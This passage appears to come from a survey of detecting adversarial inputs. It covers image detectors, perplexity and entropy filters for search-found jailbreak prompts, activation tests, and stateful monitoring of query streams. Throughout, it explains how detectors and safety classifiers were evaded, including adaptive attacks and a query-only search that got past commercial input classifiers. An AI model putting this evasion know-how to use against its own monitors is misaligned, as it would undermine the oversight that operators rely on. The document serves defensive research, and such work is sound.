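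*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) combines two tests. The first adds random noise to the picture and measures how much the classifier's probabilities change. The second attacks the picture again and counts the gradient steps until the label changes. Random noise has little effect on an ordinary photograph, but an attack can change its label in a few steps. The first test catches altered pictures near the border with another class, because they are more sensitive to noise, and the second catches those deep inside the wrong class, because their labels take more steps to change. For small changes on ImageNet, the combined detector caught about 98% of altered pictures at a 5% false positive rate when the attacker didn't account for the detector.

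### Carlini and Wagner's test of ten detectors

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner put ten detectors from seven recent papers through the same evaluation. They used two datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits). The attackers had zero, limited or perfect knowledge, the three levels described earlier.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. The classifier with an extra label caught 98.5% of altered digits, but when the attackers also optimized against the detector, every attempt succeeded. The average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

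| Detector | Pictures | Caught when ignored | Average L2 change without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label for altered pictures | Digits | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | Digits | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network on the inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% (28% false positives) | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Kernel density | Digits | Detected, no rate given | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Dropout | Digits | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |
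| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | About five times larger, at 1.1 |

Most of the detectors did worse on the photographs in CIFAR-10 than on digits. The extra-label and separate-network detectors caught 70% of altered photographs only at a 40% false positive rate. The density method failed completely, because 80% of the altered photographs lay in denser regions than the originals. Developers can therefore infer little about how a detector will perform on photographs from its results on digits.

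Attackers did not need access to the defender's detector. In one experiment, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data and the defender the other half. Pictures built to fool the attacker's version of the extra-label classifier also fooled the defender's version 98% of the time. The average change to the pictures was 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither side had a detector.

The dropout test also shows how a weak evaluation can make a detector seem more robust than it is. When Carlini and Wagner first tried an adaptive attack, the detector still caught 60% of altered images. They found that their objective was poorly suited to gradient descent, and a better one fooled the detector 98% of the time. If they had stopped at the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. Designers who attack their own detectors have less reason to keep looking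 for a stronger attack.

### Does detection still raise the attacker's cost?

Even if attackers can beat every detector, a defender may still want one because beating it takes effort. To evade the density and dropout tests on images of digits, attackers had to make changes that were on average 86% and 80% larger, respectively, which is about the point where people begin to notice them. Evading the two trained networks took changes only 10% to 13% larger, a difference nobody would see.

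On CIFAR-10, even large relative increases in the size of the change are invisible. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly, an L2 distance of 0.169 alters each number by 0.003, which is less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Evading the inner-layer detector raises this to about one level, and evading the dropout detector raises it to about five. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, but the altered pictures still looked normal. If only software handles the pictures, the attacker may not care whether the changes are visible.

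A detector can also increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. Fisher and colleagues point out that an attacker with a copy of the system can discard every picture that the copy flags and submit only the rest. If the detector catches 99.9% of altered pictures, this takes about 1,000 attempts per usable picture, all on the attacker's own computer. This is best-of-N selection with the detector's verdict as the score. The same detection rate protects far better against an attacker with no copy, because each failed attempt reaches the defender, who can watch for repeated queries.

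Detection makes attacks harder, most of all when the attacker has no copy of the system to practise on and a person inspects the images. It may make almost no difference for an automated service whose model and detector are public.

### Conflicting tests and secret ones

Yu and colleagues designed their pair of tests in direct response to these failures. An attacker who moves a picture deeper into the wrong class to pass the noise test makes it harder for the picture to leave that class, and so risks failing the gradient-step test. Their adaptive attack showed this tradeoff on ImageNet. At a 20% false positive rate, the noise test caught 59% of altered pictures and the gradient-step test caught 21% under one setting of the attack. Under another setting, the noise test caught 7% and the gradient-step test caught 72%.

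At a 20% false positive rate, the combined detector caught at least 49% of altered images in every setting tested. An older method, which compares the classifier's answers before and after simple image smoothing, caught almost nothing under the same conditions. But 49% is a modest result at that false positive rate. If one image in a thousand is altered, only about one alarm in 400 is correct. At a 10% false positive rate, the detector's worst result was 26%, and on CIFAR-10 it was 19%. Checking an ordinary photograph took about five seconds, mostly on gradient steps.

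These rates are also upper limits, because the designers measured them using their own attacks. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen published defences, including this method, and evaded it.

Another response is to keep part of the detector secret. Dathathri and colleagues choose a secret set of small random nudges and train the classifier to respond to each in a prescribed way when it is applied to an ordinary picture. The detector applies the nudges to a new picture and checks the responses. When attackers had the classifier but not the nudges, and optimized against random guesses at them, the detector still separated 100 test pictures perfectly. Attackers who trained substitute models did somewhat better. About 55% of their pictures fooled the real classifier, and the detector's AUROC on those was 0.95. An attacker who knew the nudges could defeat the detector with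 a lot of computation.

Fisher and colleagues propose drawing a fresh selection of neuron sets for each picture, so that passing the test on the attacker's own copy no longer guarantees passing it on the real system. They did not run an attack that takes the detector into account, which is necessary to evaluate the idea. An attacker could look for pictures that pass most selections, as Carlini and Wagner did when they found pictures that fooled nearly every random version of the dropout network. How well this works depends on how much the neuron sets have in common.

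### Testing a batch of images

A defender who sees many pictures can ask whether the whole batch looks like ordinary traffic. Grosse and colleagues used a two-sample test for this. It computes the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)],

where k measures the similarity of two pictures, x and x′ come from a trusted set, and y and y′ come from the batch. The result is zero if both sets follow the same distribution. To set the alarm level, the tester pools the two sets, reshuffles them many times and recomputes the discrepancy for each random split. An alarm at the 5% level means that the real split gave a larger value than 95% of the random ones.

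With 50 altered inputs, all 200 repetitions of the test raised an alarm for most of the datasets and models that Grosse and colleagues tried. The test needed 100 inputs to detect one attack, and it never detected digits altered to fool a decision tree. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their stronger attack, which makes smaller changes. The test found no difference with 100 digits, or even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They concluded that statistical tests would need substantial changes to be useful.

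*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) made such changes. They argue that the older test mainly compares averages, whereas attacks also change how activations spread. Their method combines two statistics, the first of which compares the spread of activations in the batch with the spread in the trusted set. The second compares how much the activations scatter when random noise is added to every picture. On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 4/255 per pixel value and a 5% false positive rate, the combined test detected every batch of ten altered photographs. A recent version of the maximum mean discrepancy test detected 29% of them.

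The researchers also ran an adaptive attack that raises the classifier's error while lowering the test statistic. With ten photographs per batch, the attack reduced the detection rate of the spread statistic alone from 100% to 19%, but reduced that of the noise statistic only from 49% to 39%. The combined test still detected 82% of batches, and 99.8% with twenty photographs per batch. This is the best result against an adaptive attack among the image detectors discussed here, although nobody outside the team ran the attack.

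The test also assumes that the attacker fills the whole batch. In batches of 50 photographs, with an attack not designed to evade the detector, the combined test detected 90% of batches containing 20 altered photographs but only 35% of those containing 10. An attacker who needs to get only one photograph past a busy service can easily submit fewer than 10 per batch. As with pooled answers, harmless changes such as a new type of camera can also set off the test, and an alarm does not identify which photographs were altered.

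### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often report high detection rates. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) gives accuracy and AUROC of mostly 0.98 to 0.99 on ImageNet across six attacks. How useful such figures are to a defender depends on whether the attacker took the detector into account, and many evaluations don't test this. *FeatureLens* (2025) reduces each picture to 51 numbers describing its frequencies, edges and textures, and tests small classifiers on known attacks, unfamiliar attacks and pictures meant to make a chatbot break its rules. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reads features from inside models that handle both images and text. It sets its detection threshold for a 2% false positive rate, which is good practice, and then varies the dataset and the type of attack. The attacker doesn't try to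 evade the detector in any of these settings.

Other teams do run adaptive tests. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, includes attackers with full knowledge of the detector. So does the final evaluation of *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving a detector from one classifier to another. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each picture with a fixed list of text descriptions and looks for unusual patterns of similarity. Its tests also include attacks aimed at the detector.

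How robust a detector appears depends heavily on the attack used to test it, as one of the older fingerprints shows. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors of unfamiliar inputs against attacks aimed only at the classifier. They rated two as partly robust, both of which use the Mahalanobis distance. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked a simplified Mahalanobis detector directly, 97% to 100% of the altered pictures got past it.

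*Learning to Verify* has the most informative evaluation of a recent single-image detector, because it attacks every detector through that detector's own score. Its detector uses a second classifier, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the first. Throughout training, the researchers generate pictures that fool the first classifier and challenge the current verifier, then train the verifier to give the original label. In use, the system rejects a picture if the verifier assigns too little probability to the first classifier's answer. The researchers set the detection thresholds for a false positive rate of about 5%.

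Under PGD attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, 57% of altered pictures got past the verifier on both CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs, and 51% did on STL-10, another photo dataset. At least 97% got past each of four older kinds of detector. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector scored pictures altered to beat it as more normal than real photographs in over 99% of comparisons. The verifier is clearly better than the older detectors, but an attacker with a copy of it needs about two attempts per picture. At a 1% false positive rate, it catches only 22% to 29% of altered pictures.

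The verifier did much worse against a kind of attack it had not been trained on, which limited the L2 distance to 3.0. About 95% of altered pictures passed on CIFAR-10 and on the house numbers. On CIFAR-10 the verifier flagged altered pictures slightly less often than clean ones. The size of the change may be part of the reason. For a picture of 3,072 numbers, a limit of 8/255 on each number keeps the L2 distance below 1.74, so the new attack could make much larger changes than the verifier had seen in training. On STL-10 only 38% passed. Its pictures are originally nine times as large, and if the researchers kept them at that size, the same L2 limit would have allowed less change per pixel.

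Nearly all of the verifier's resistance comes from training it on attacks against itself. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, omitting this training raised the share of altered pictures that passed from 54% to 99.8%. Training on altered pictures similarly makes ordinary classifiers more robust, but they too tend to be weak against kinds of change they did not train on. This similarity fits a proof by Tramèr that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification.

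## Testing text prompts for signs of search

Image detectors have to rely on side effects because nobody has a good estimate of how probable a particular photograph is. Any language model can estimate this for text, so a tester can check directly whether a prompt resembles what people write. Prompts found by swapping one token at a time usually fail this check badly, but prompts selected from candidates written by a language model usually pass.

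### Why swapping tokens produces gibberish

A plain token search looks for a prompt q that minimizes −log P(a | q), where a is the answer the searcher wants. This objective ignores how likely anyone is to write q, and readable prompts are so rare that a search that doesn't favor them will almost never end on one. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 10⁵¹ strings of ten tokens. If a writer has around 100 plausible choices at each step, about 10²⁰ of those strings are readable, or one in 10³¹.

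Nando Tezoh and colleagues ran token searches on 371 trivia questions. One search, for a prompt with the answer "Sebastian Vettel", a racing driver, returned a string that starts with the German word "Ich" and later contains "scoreboard racing driver" followed immediately by the name of a programming error. Many such strings made the model more confident of the answer than the human question did. Even when the objective included −log P(q) to penalize unlikely prompts, the results came near human fluency only if the search started from a question drafted by another model. How garbled the prompt is therefore depends on both the search's starting point and its objective.

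Melamed and colleagues tested how much each token in a prompt mattered by deleting it and measuring the change in the model's continuations as a KL divergence. In the searched prompt that replaced one about Tom playing in the grass, deleting the final full stop gave a divergence of 16.23. Deleting "Bee" gave 2.75, and no other token exceeded 0.74. Natural prompts also depend on a few tokens, but grammar constrains the rest, whereas in a searched prompt the rest can be almost anything. Searched prompts also contained more tokens that were rare in the training data. The researchers suggest that the model has learned less about these tokens, which may give the search a stronger signal.

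### How a perplexity filter works

The surprise of a token with probability p is −ln p. A perplexity filter averages this over a prompt's tokens, which gives the logarithm of the perplexity, and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. A token with a probability of 5% has a surprise of 3.0 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 8,000 has a surprise of 9.0 nats.

Suppose a prompt has 30 ordinary tokens with an average surprise of 3 nats, followed by 10 searched tokens with an average of 9. The average for the whole prompt is

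(30 × 3 + 10 × 9) / 40 = 4.5 nats,

which is a perplexity of 90. The ordinary tokens alone would have a perplexity of 20. If the threshold is 5 nats, or a perplexity of 148, the prompt passes because the ordinary text dilutes the searched string. A windowed filter avoids this by averaging over short stretches and using the highest average. With windows of 10 tokens, the last window averages 9 nats, a perplexity of about 8,100, and the filter raises an alarm. Short windows catch short strings, but they also react to brief stretches of odd, innocent text.

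*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both versions on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse) produced by a Greedy Coordinate Gradient search. The researchers set each threshold at the highest perplexity in a standard collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so none of those requests set off the filter. Both versions caught every jailbreak, but they could also flag harmless requests from another collection.

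Perplexity tests easily produce false alarms. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the early language model GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, but misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. According to the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), Alon and Kamfonas ran into the same problem in 2023 and trained a classifier to reduce false alarms.

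A threshold that suits one kind of text can also fail on another. *SCI-Defense* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 429 honest descriptions and 1,776 texts that a search had optimized to raise items in language models' rankings. The search objective included a term for fluency. A threshold of 20,000, carried over from other data, caught 22% of the optimized texts with a false positive rate of 0.23%. By the paper's calculation, a threshold of about 8,757 would have caught between 23% and 63% with a false positive rate of 1%. To set the threshold, a defender therefore needs a sample of ordinary traffic from the service where the filter will run.

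### Queries that gave their owners away

People who use search to find prompts that protect their own property leave the same trace in those prompts as attackers do. For example, a developer who releases a model may later want to prove that a company is running a copy without permission. One method uses token search to find a query that makes only that model give a secret reply. The developer then sends the query to the suspected service and checks for the reply. Researchers call this model fingerprinting, where "fingerprint" refers to a way of identifying the model rather than to the trace left by a search.

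Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, played a dishonest company hosting the copy. Their host measures the perplexity of each incoming query with a small language model and refuses to answer queries whose perplexity is too high. They compared 128 ownership queries from a scheme called RoFL with messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The perplexities hardly overlapped, so the host could refuse almost every ownership query while answering nearly all ordinary ones. The rightful owner had found these queries by search and they were harmless, but the filter caught them as easily as it catches jailbreaks.

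Nasery and colleagues also identify a case in which perplexity is the best possible statistic. Suppose ordinary prompts follow the language model's probabilities, and the alternative is a string of tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of V tokens. Under the alternative, any string of n tokens has probability V⁻ⁿ, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

n · (average surprise − ln V).

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test separates uniform noise from ordinary text of the same length better than perplexity does. But searched prompts are not uniform noise. They often keep words related to the target, as "racing driver" shows, and some searches produce much more fluent text. Another statistic may work better for those prompts.

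### Searches that produce readable prompts

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested filters on harder cases. They collected 1,012 attack prompts, each a harmful request followed by text from one of five search methods, some of which aim for fluency. For comparison, they selected 1,012 harmless prompts with perplexities similar to those of the more fluent attacks. Because of this matching, whole-prompt perplexity performed near chance, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51 across six models. The best windowed filter for each model still reached 0.77 to 0.91, because even fairly fluent searches tend to leave short stretches of unlikely text.

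Their own detector uses entropy, which is the surprise the model expects on average at the next token, before seeing it. They reason that a position with high entropy offers a search more plausible tokens to choose from. The detector takes a typical entropy μ and a spread σ from the fixed instructions that the service's operator places before every conversation. It then converts the entropy H_t at each token of the user's message into Z_t = (H_t − μ)/σ and keeps a running sum,

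W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t).

In ordinary text, low values keep bringing the running sum back to zero. A long run of slightly high values makes it grow until it crosses the alarm level. This detector reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. On Llama 2 7B, a running sum of surprise reached 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a running sum of entropy and 0.78 for the highest surprise of any single token. Adding up weak evidence along the prompt seems to matter more than whether the detector uses surprise or entropy.

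Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the alarm threshold that maximized F1 on equal numbers of harmless prompts and prompts found by search. Their figures for Llama 2 imply that the detector caught about 85% of the prompts found by search and falsely flagged about 22% of the harmless ones. They picked the harmless prompts to be difficult, so the false positive rate on normal traffic may be lower. But at these rates, if one prompt in a hundred came from a search, only about one alarm in 27 would be correct.

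When a language model does the rewriting, the text may contain no unlikely stretches. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes an attack in which one model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt, for up to ten attempts. This is a search because it stops at the first prompt that works, but the prompts read as ordinary conversation. Against one model with no added defence, a fixed set of prompts succeeded on 34% of the harmful tasks and the search on 74%. In a sample of 100 tasks, the search succeeded on 70 even when the rewriting model could not see the replies, so most of the gain came from trying repeatedly.

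An attacker who tries repeatedly may leave no sign of it in the prompt that succeeds. If the attempts are independent draws from the same distribution, a prompt that succeeds after nine failures has the same distribution as one that succeeds on the first try. No test on that prompt alone can distinguish the two cases, however much computing power it uses. The only evidence of the search is the nine failures, so a defender can detect it only by examining the sequence of queries.

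### Tests that look inside the model

A company that runs the model can also check whether the model processes searched prompts differently from natural ones. Melamed and colleagues got the clearest result. At each layer, they picked the neurons whose average activations differed most between natural prompts and their optimized counterparts, then trained a simple classifier on only those neurons. The classifiers were highly accurate even with few neurons, while the same procedure could hardly distinguish one set of natural prompts from another. Both prompts in each pair produce similar continuations and neither is an attack, so the classifiers cannot be relying on harmful intent. They may be responding to the odd vocabulary, though, and the researchers did not test them on readable searched prompts.

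Most other tests of activations look for jailbreaks, whether or not a search produced them. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) classifies prompts by their activations at each layer and reports high F1 scores. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tracks how uncertainty at the intermediate layers changes from one token of the prompt to the next. *TrajGuard* (2026) monitors the reply as the model writes it, measuring the Mahalanobis distance between the model's activations and those from harmless conversations.

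Gradient tests measure how the model would respond to small changes. GradSafe computes how the model's parameters would change if it were trained to comply with the prompt, and compares this change with those for known harmful prompts. Gradient Cuff estimates how much a slight shift in the prompt's internal representation changes the model's tendency to refuse. Stability tests edit the prompt itself. SmoothLLM makes several copies with random character changes and compares the replies. A token search fits a string to one exact sequence of tokens, so a few edits often stop it from working, while a plainly worded request keeps its meaning.

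In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared these detectors on Llama 2, using prompts from token search. SmoothLLM caught 95% of these prompts at a 6% false positive rate, Gradient Cuff 90% at 5%, and GradSafe 71% at 4%. In a second comparison, which took its ordinary prompts from other sources, SmoothLLM's AUROC was only 0.55 and Gradient Cuff's 0.57, while GradSafe's was 0.90. A detector that catches 95% at a 6% false positive rate must have an AUROC of at least 0.89 on the same data, so a difference in the data greatly affected the results. The most likely cause is the ordinary prompts, which in the second comparison included real messages from chatbot users and harmless requests with alarming words.

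### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

Zhang and colleagues' proposed detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, compares a new prompt with a bank of known ones at every layer of the model. The bank holds 800 harmless requests and 800 plainly harmful ones, and the tester needs no examples of jailbreaks. A quarter of the harmless requests contain alarming words, as in "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" For each request in the bank, the tester records the last token's activations at every layer.

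The tester then runs the new prompt through the model. At each layer, the detector sorts all 1,600 bank requests by their distance from the new prompt, finds the ten nearest harmless ones and averages their positions in the list. If the ten nearest requests are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If the 20 nearest are harmful and the next ten are harmless, those ten take positions 21 to 30 and the average is 25.5. The version of Llama 2 in these tests has 32 layers, so each prompt produces a sequence of 32 averages.

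The tester uses an isolation forest to check whether the sequence is unusual. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random, and an outlier ends up on its own after fewer splits than a typical point. The tester fits the forest only on sequences from harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that the forest flags 5% of them.

The method assumes that a harmless prompt stays near other harmless prompts throughout the model. A jailbreak combines a harmful request with text meant to prevent a refusal. Among the prompts the researchers plotted, the jailbreaks were closer to harmful requests in the middle layers and moved towards harmless ones in the deeper layers. Sorting by distance discards the raw activation values and keeps only which requests are nearest. The researchers expect the nearest requests to vary less between models than the raw values do.

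On Llama 2, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks from token search at a 5% false positive rate on ordinary prompts, and falsely flagged only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words. These alarming prompts came from the same collection in both the bank and the test. That probably helped but doesn't fully explain the result, because training other detectors on similar examples usually lowered their true positive rates along with their false positive rates. The detector is much weaker when fewer false positives are allowed. In a separate test, it caught 74% of token-search jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate and 19% at 0.1%.

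Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptive optimizer with full access to the model and the detector. The detector caught 85% of its prompts on the model Vicuna and 76% on Llama 2, with false positive rates of 4% and 5%. Other detectors have mostly failed against adaptive search, both in these experiments and in an October 2025 study by Nasr and others. This detector may have done better partly because the attack was weak. Positions in a sorted list change in jumps, so the optimizer could not follow the gradient of the detector's score and had to use an approximation. A better approximation might make the attack more effective, as happened with the dropout test for images, and the researchers expect that stronger attacks may appear.

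The four language models in the study have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. Leading models in 2026 are far more capable, and many write out their reasoning before they answer, so the pattern across layers may not hold for them.

### Separating search from harmful intent

The usual evaluation compares ordinary harmless prompts with harmful prompts found by search. The two groups differ in both harmfulness and origin, so a detector of harm and a detector of search can both score well. Telling these detectors apart also requires testing them on harmful prompts written without search and harmless prompts found by search.

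| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| **No search** | An everyday question | A plain request for help in poisoning a neighbour |
| **Search** | A garbled string that stands in for a children's story | A jailbreak found by token search |

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics responds largely to whether a request is harmful. One of the ten attacks in its evaluation translates harmful requests into a less common language, which involves no search. The detector's AUROC on these translations was 0.91 to 0.95, slightly below its 0.93 to 0.98 on token search. A harmful request in plain English would probably set it off too, because the nearest requests in the bank would be harmful ones. An alarm therefore does not show that anyone searched for the prompt, though it is useful to a company that wants to block harmful requests.

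Detectors can also miss searched texts. *SCI-Defense* includes a detector of persuasive language, meant to catch people who manipulate rankings. The detector flagged none of the 1,776 searched texts because they contained no persuasion.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) describes a method that tries to separate a prompt's goal from its framing, which is how the request is presented. The method learns a representation of each and flags a prompt if its framing is more unusual than that of 95% of harmless prompts. This comes closer to testing how someone constructed the prompt, but a person can invent an unusual framing without a search.

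Prompt injections are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 32,000 pages with injections from real websites and asked current models whether each page contained one, regardless of how the attacker arrived at the wording. GPT-6 Astra falsely flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. A much smaller detector, trained on pairs of pages that differed only in the injection, falsely flagged 1% to 7% of them. Training on matched pairs keeps a detector from learning incidental differences in topic or layout. A detector of search could be trained the same way, by pairing each searched prompt with an unsearched one that makes the same request.

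Using a test for searched text to choose which prompts to check for harm can leave some harmful prompts unchecked. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their running sum to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a slower classifier of harmful content. This cut calls to one version of Llama Guard by 42% without reducing F1. But all the harmful prompts in their stream of 17,297 contained searched text. In real use, a harmful request in plain words might not raise the running sum, so it could skip the harm check.

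## Spotting the search in a sequence of queries

A successful prompt may show no sign of search, but the service also received the failed attempts that came before it. An optimizer without access to a model's internals must learn from the model's replies, so it usually sends many queries, most of them small changes to earlier ones. Stateful detection looks for this repetition by storing past queries, comparing each new query with them, and raising an alarm when too many are similar. A detector that judges each query alone, such as a perplexity filter, is stateless.

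### Why the queries resemble one another

Suppose an image service returns only a label, and an attacker wants it to label a particular photograph of a dog as a cat. A single label gives the attacker little information about which change would help, so gradient-estimation attacks send many slightly different versions of the current picture and count how often each label comes back. The attacker uses these counts in place of the classifier's confidence to decide how to change the picture next. Boundary-following attacks start from a picture of a cat and move it towards the dog in small steps, keeping only the steps after which the service still returns "cat".

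Both kinds of attack change the image in small steps and must end close to the original photograph, so many of their queries are nearly identical. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that consecutive queries in such attacks were 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen pairs of ImageNet photographs.

### Comparing each query with its nearest neighbours

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used a neural network E to turn each picture into a code of 256 numbers. They trained it to minimize

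‖E(a) − E(a′)‖² + max(0, m² − ‖E(b) − E(c)‖²),

where a′ is a rotated, brightened or otherwise altered version of picture a, and b and c are two different pictures. The first term pulls the codes of a and a′ together, and the second pushes the codes of b and c at least a distance m apart.

For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest codes among the account's earlier queries and averages their distances. It raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold, which the researchers chose so that 0.1% of ordinary training pictures would trigger an alarm. The service then closes the account and clears its history, so an attacker loses one account per alarm.

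| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success rate | Queries | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary following, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Gradient estimation, brightness varied | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| Gradient estimation, disguised by a trained network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Substitute model trained on the replies | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The unmodified attacks set off an alarm about every 51 queries, the minimum possible because the detector needs 50 stored codes for comparison. Attackers who knew about the detector altered each picture before sending it to make their queries look less alike. The most successful alteration still used up 97 accounts per adversarial example, compared with 12 against a detector that compared raw pixels instead of codes.

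### Blacklight

Closing accounts does little to stop an attacker who has many. The detector from Chen and colleagues clears its history after each alarm, so it flags at most one query in 51. Li and colleagues found that attackers who kept going after each alarm succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

*Blacklight* instead keeps one record for all users and rejects every query that it flags. It first rounds the pixel values coarsely, which removes very small changes. It then slides a window of 20 values along the picture, one value at a time, and computes a hash of each window, which is a short code that is hard to reverse. It includes a secret random number in each hash calculation so that attackers cannot predict the result. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 windows, and *Blacklight* keeps the 50 highest hashes. It flags the picture if more than 25 of them match the hashes of any one stored picture.

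Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 windows. If D of the N windows differ between two pictures, their stored sets share about 50·(1 − D/N) hashes, so two pictures usually match when they share more than half of their windows.

Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four image datasets. *Blacklight* detected every attack, usually within seven queries, although the slowest boundary-following attack took 19 to 48. When the service rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false positive rate was below 0.1%. More efficient searches would leave less evidence. When the researchers thinned each sequence to 10 queries, the detection rate stayed at 100% for one attack but fell to 31% for another.

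Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, retested detectors of this kind and found that attackers who adapt to them can still succeed. In later work on images, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adds a second signal, the pattern over time in the model's answers to a series of queries.

### Detecting searches for jailbreaks

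The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an automated search whose only feedback is whether the service blocked each query. The search needed about 660,000 queries ($330) to get past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and 800,000 ($210) to get past OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The institute recommends monitoring traffic in batches, because better classifiers that judge one query at a time may not stop such a search. It ran the search on accounts exempt from bans, and notes that the services would probably have closed ordinary accounts after repeated flags.

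Similarity is harder to judge in text than in images. An attacker can reword a request freely, and a cluster of similar queries isn't suspicious in itself because ordinary users often ask for similar things. Current designs therefore add a second step in which a language model examines the cluster.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani et al., 2026) tests one such design. An embedding model turns each query into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The query joins the cluster with the most similar average, or starts a new one if none is similar enough. When a cluster reaches five queries, a language model reads a sample of them and decides whether together they amount to an attack. If so, the service blocks every later query that falls in the cluster, and the attacker can no longer use the replies to guide the search.

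This reduced the success rate of Boundary Point Jailbreaking from 77% to 0%. The success rate of another search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt, fell from 80% to 9%. These tests contained no ordinary traffic, which probably made the attacks easier to recognize. Searches that the researchers adapted to the defence succeeded in up to 100% of cases.

The design comes from *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026). They built it for a related problem, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and gives them to different accounts. Their version scores how suspicious each request is and calls the second model only when a request or its cluster looks suspicious enough.

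With 100 ordinary conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 66% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for a monitor that judged each conversation alone. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 ordinary conversations, that false positive rate means about 400 wrong refusals.

Six testers attacked the monitor for two months under 1,159 user IDs and tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak when they switched IDs. The monitor flagged related attempts more often as they accumulated across sessions.

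### Storage and privacy

Storing codes for images is cheap. In the design by Chen and colleagues, each code takes 512 bytes, so a user who sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would fill 5.5 gigabytes, which cost about 14 cents a month to store in 2019. *Blacklight* needs about 2 gigabytes for a million queries, and its search time hardly grows with the size of the record.

Both systems eventually delete old records, so an attacker can wait for the deletion. At 100 hours per alarm, an attack that sets off 97 alarms would take more than a year. If *Blacklight* cleared its record every day, the fastest attack that paused after each rejection would take about three years.

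An image service can discard the pictures and keep only codes or hashes, but a language-model service has to keep some of the text for the second model to read. It also has to compare what different customers wrote, which intrudes on privacy more than checking each message separately. Keeping records longer makes slow searches easier to detect but exposes more private text if the records leak.

Processing time is a smaller problem. Brown and colleagues compare each request with cluster averages rather than with every earlier conversation, and report negligible delay for about 99% of traffic.

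### False alarms from ordinary repetition

A false positive rate of 0.1% per query is high if one alarm closes an account. If false alarms were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 unrelated pictures would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Rejecting only the flagged query, as *Blacklight* does, is much less harmful. But both teams measured the rate on collections of distinct photographs, and successive frames from a security camera could look very much like a search.

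Language-model users often send similar queries. A programmer may try twenty small edits of one prompt, and a whole class may ask the same homework question. In tests by Sabolić and colleagues, adding the clusters raised the share of ordinary queries blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%. For a service with a million ordinary queries a day, that is 35,000 wrong refusals instead of 3,500. An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. With 250 queries, or 0.1% of the traffic, the researchers raised the false positive rate by a further 5.2 percentage points.

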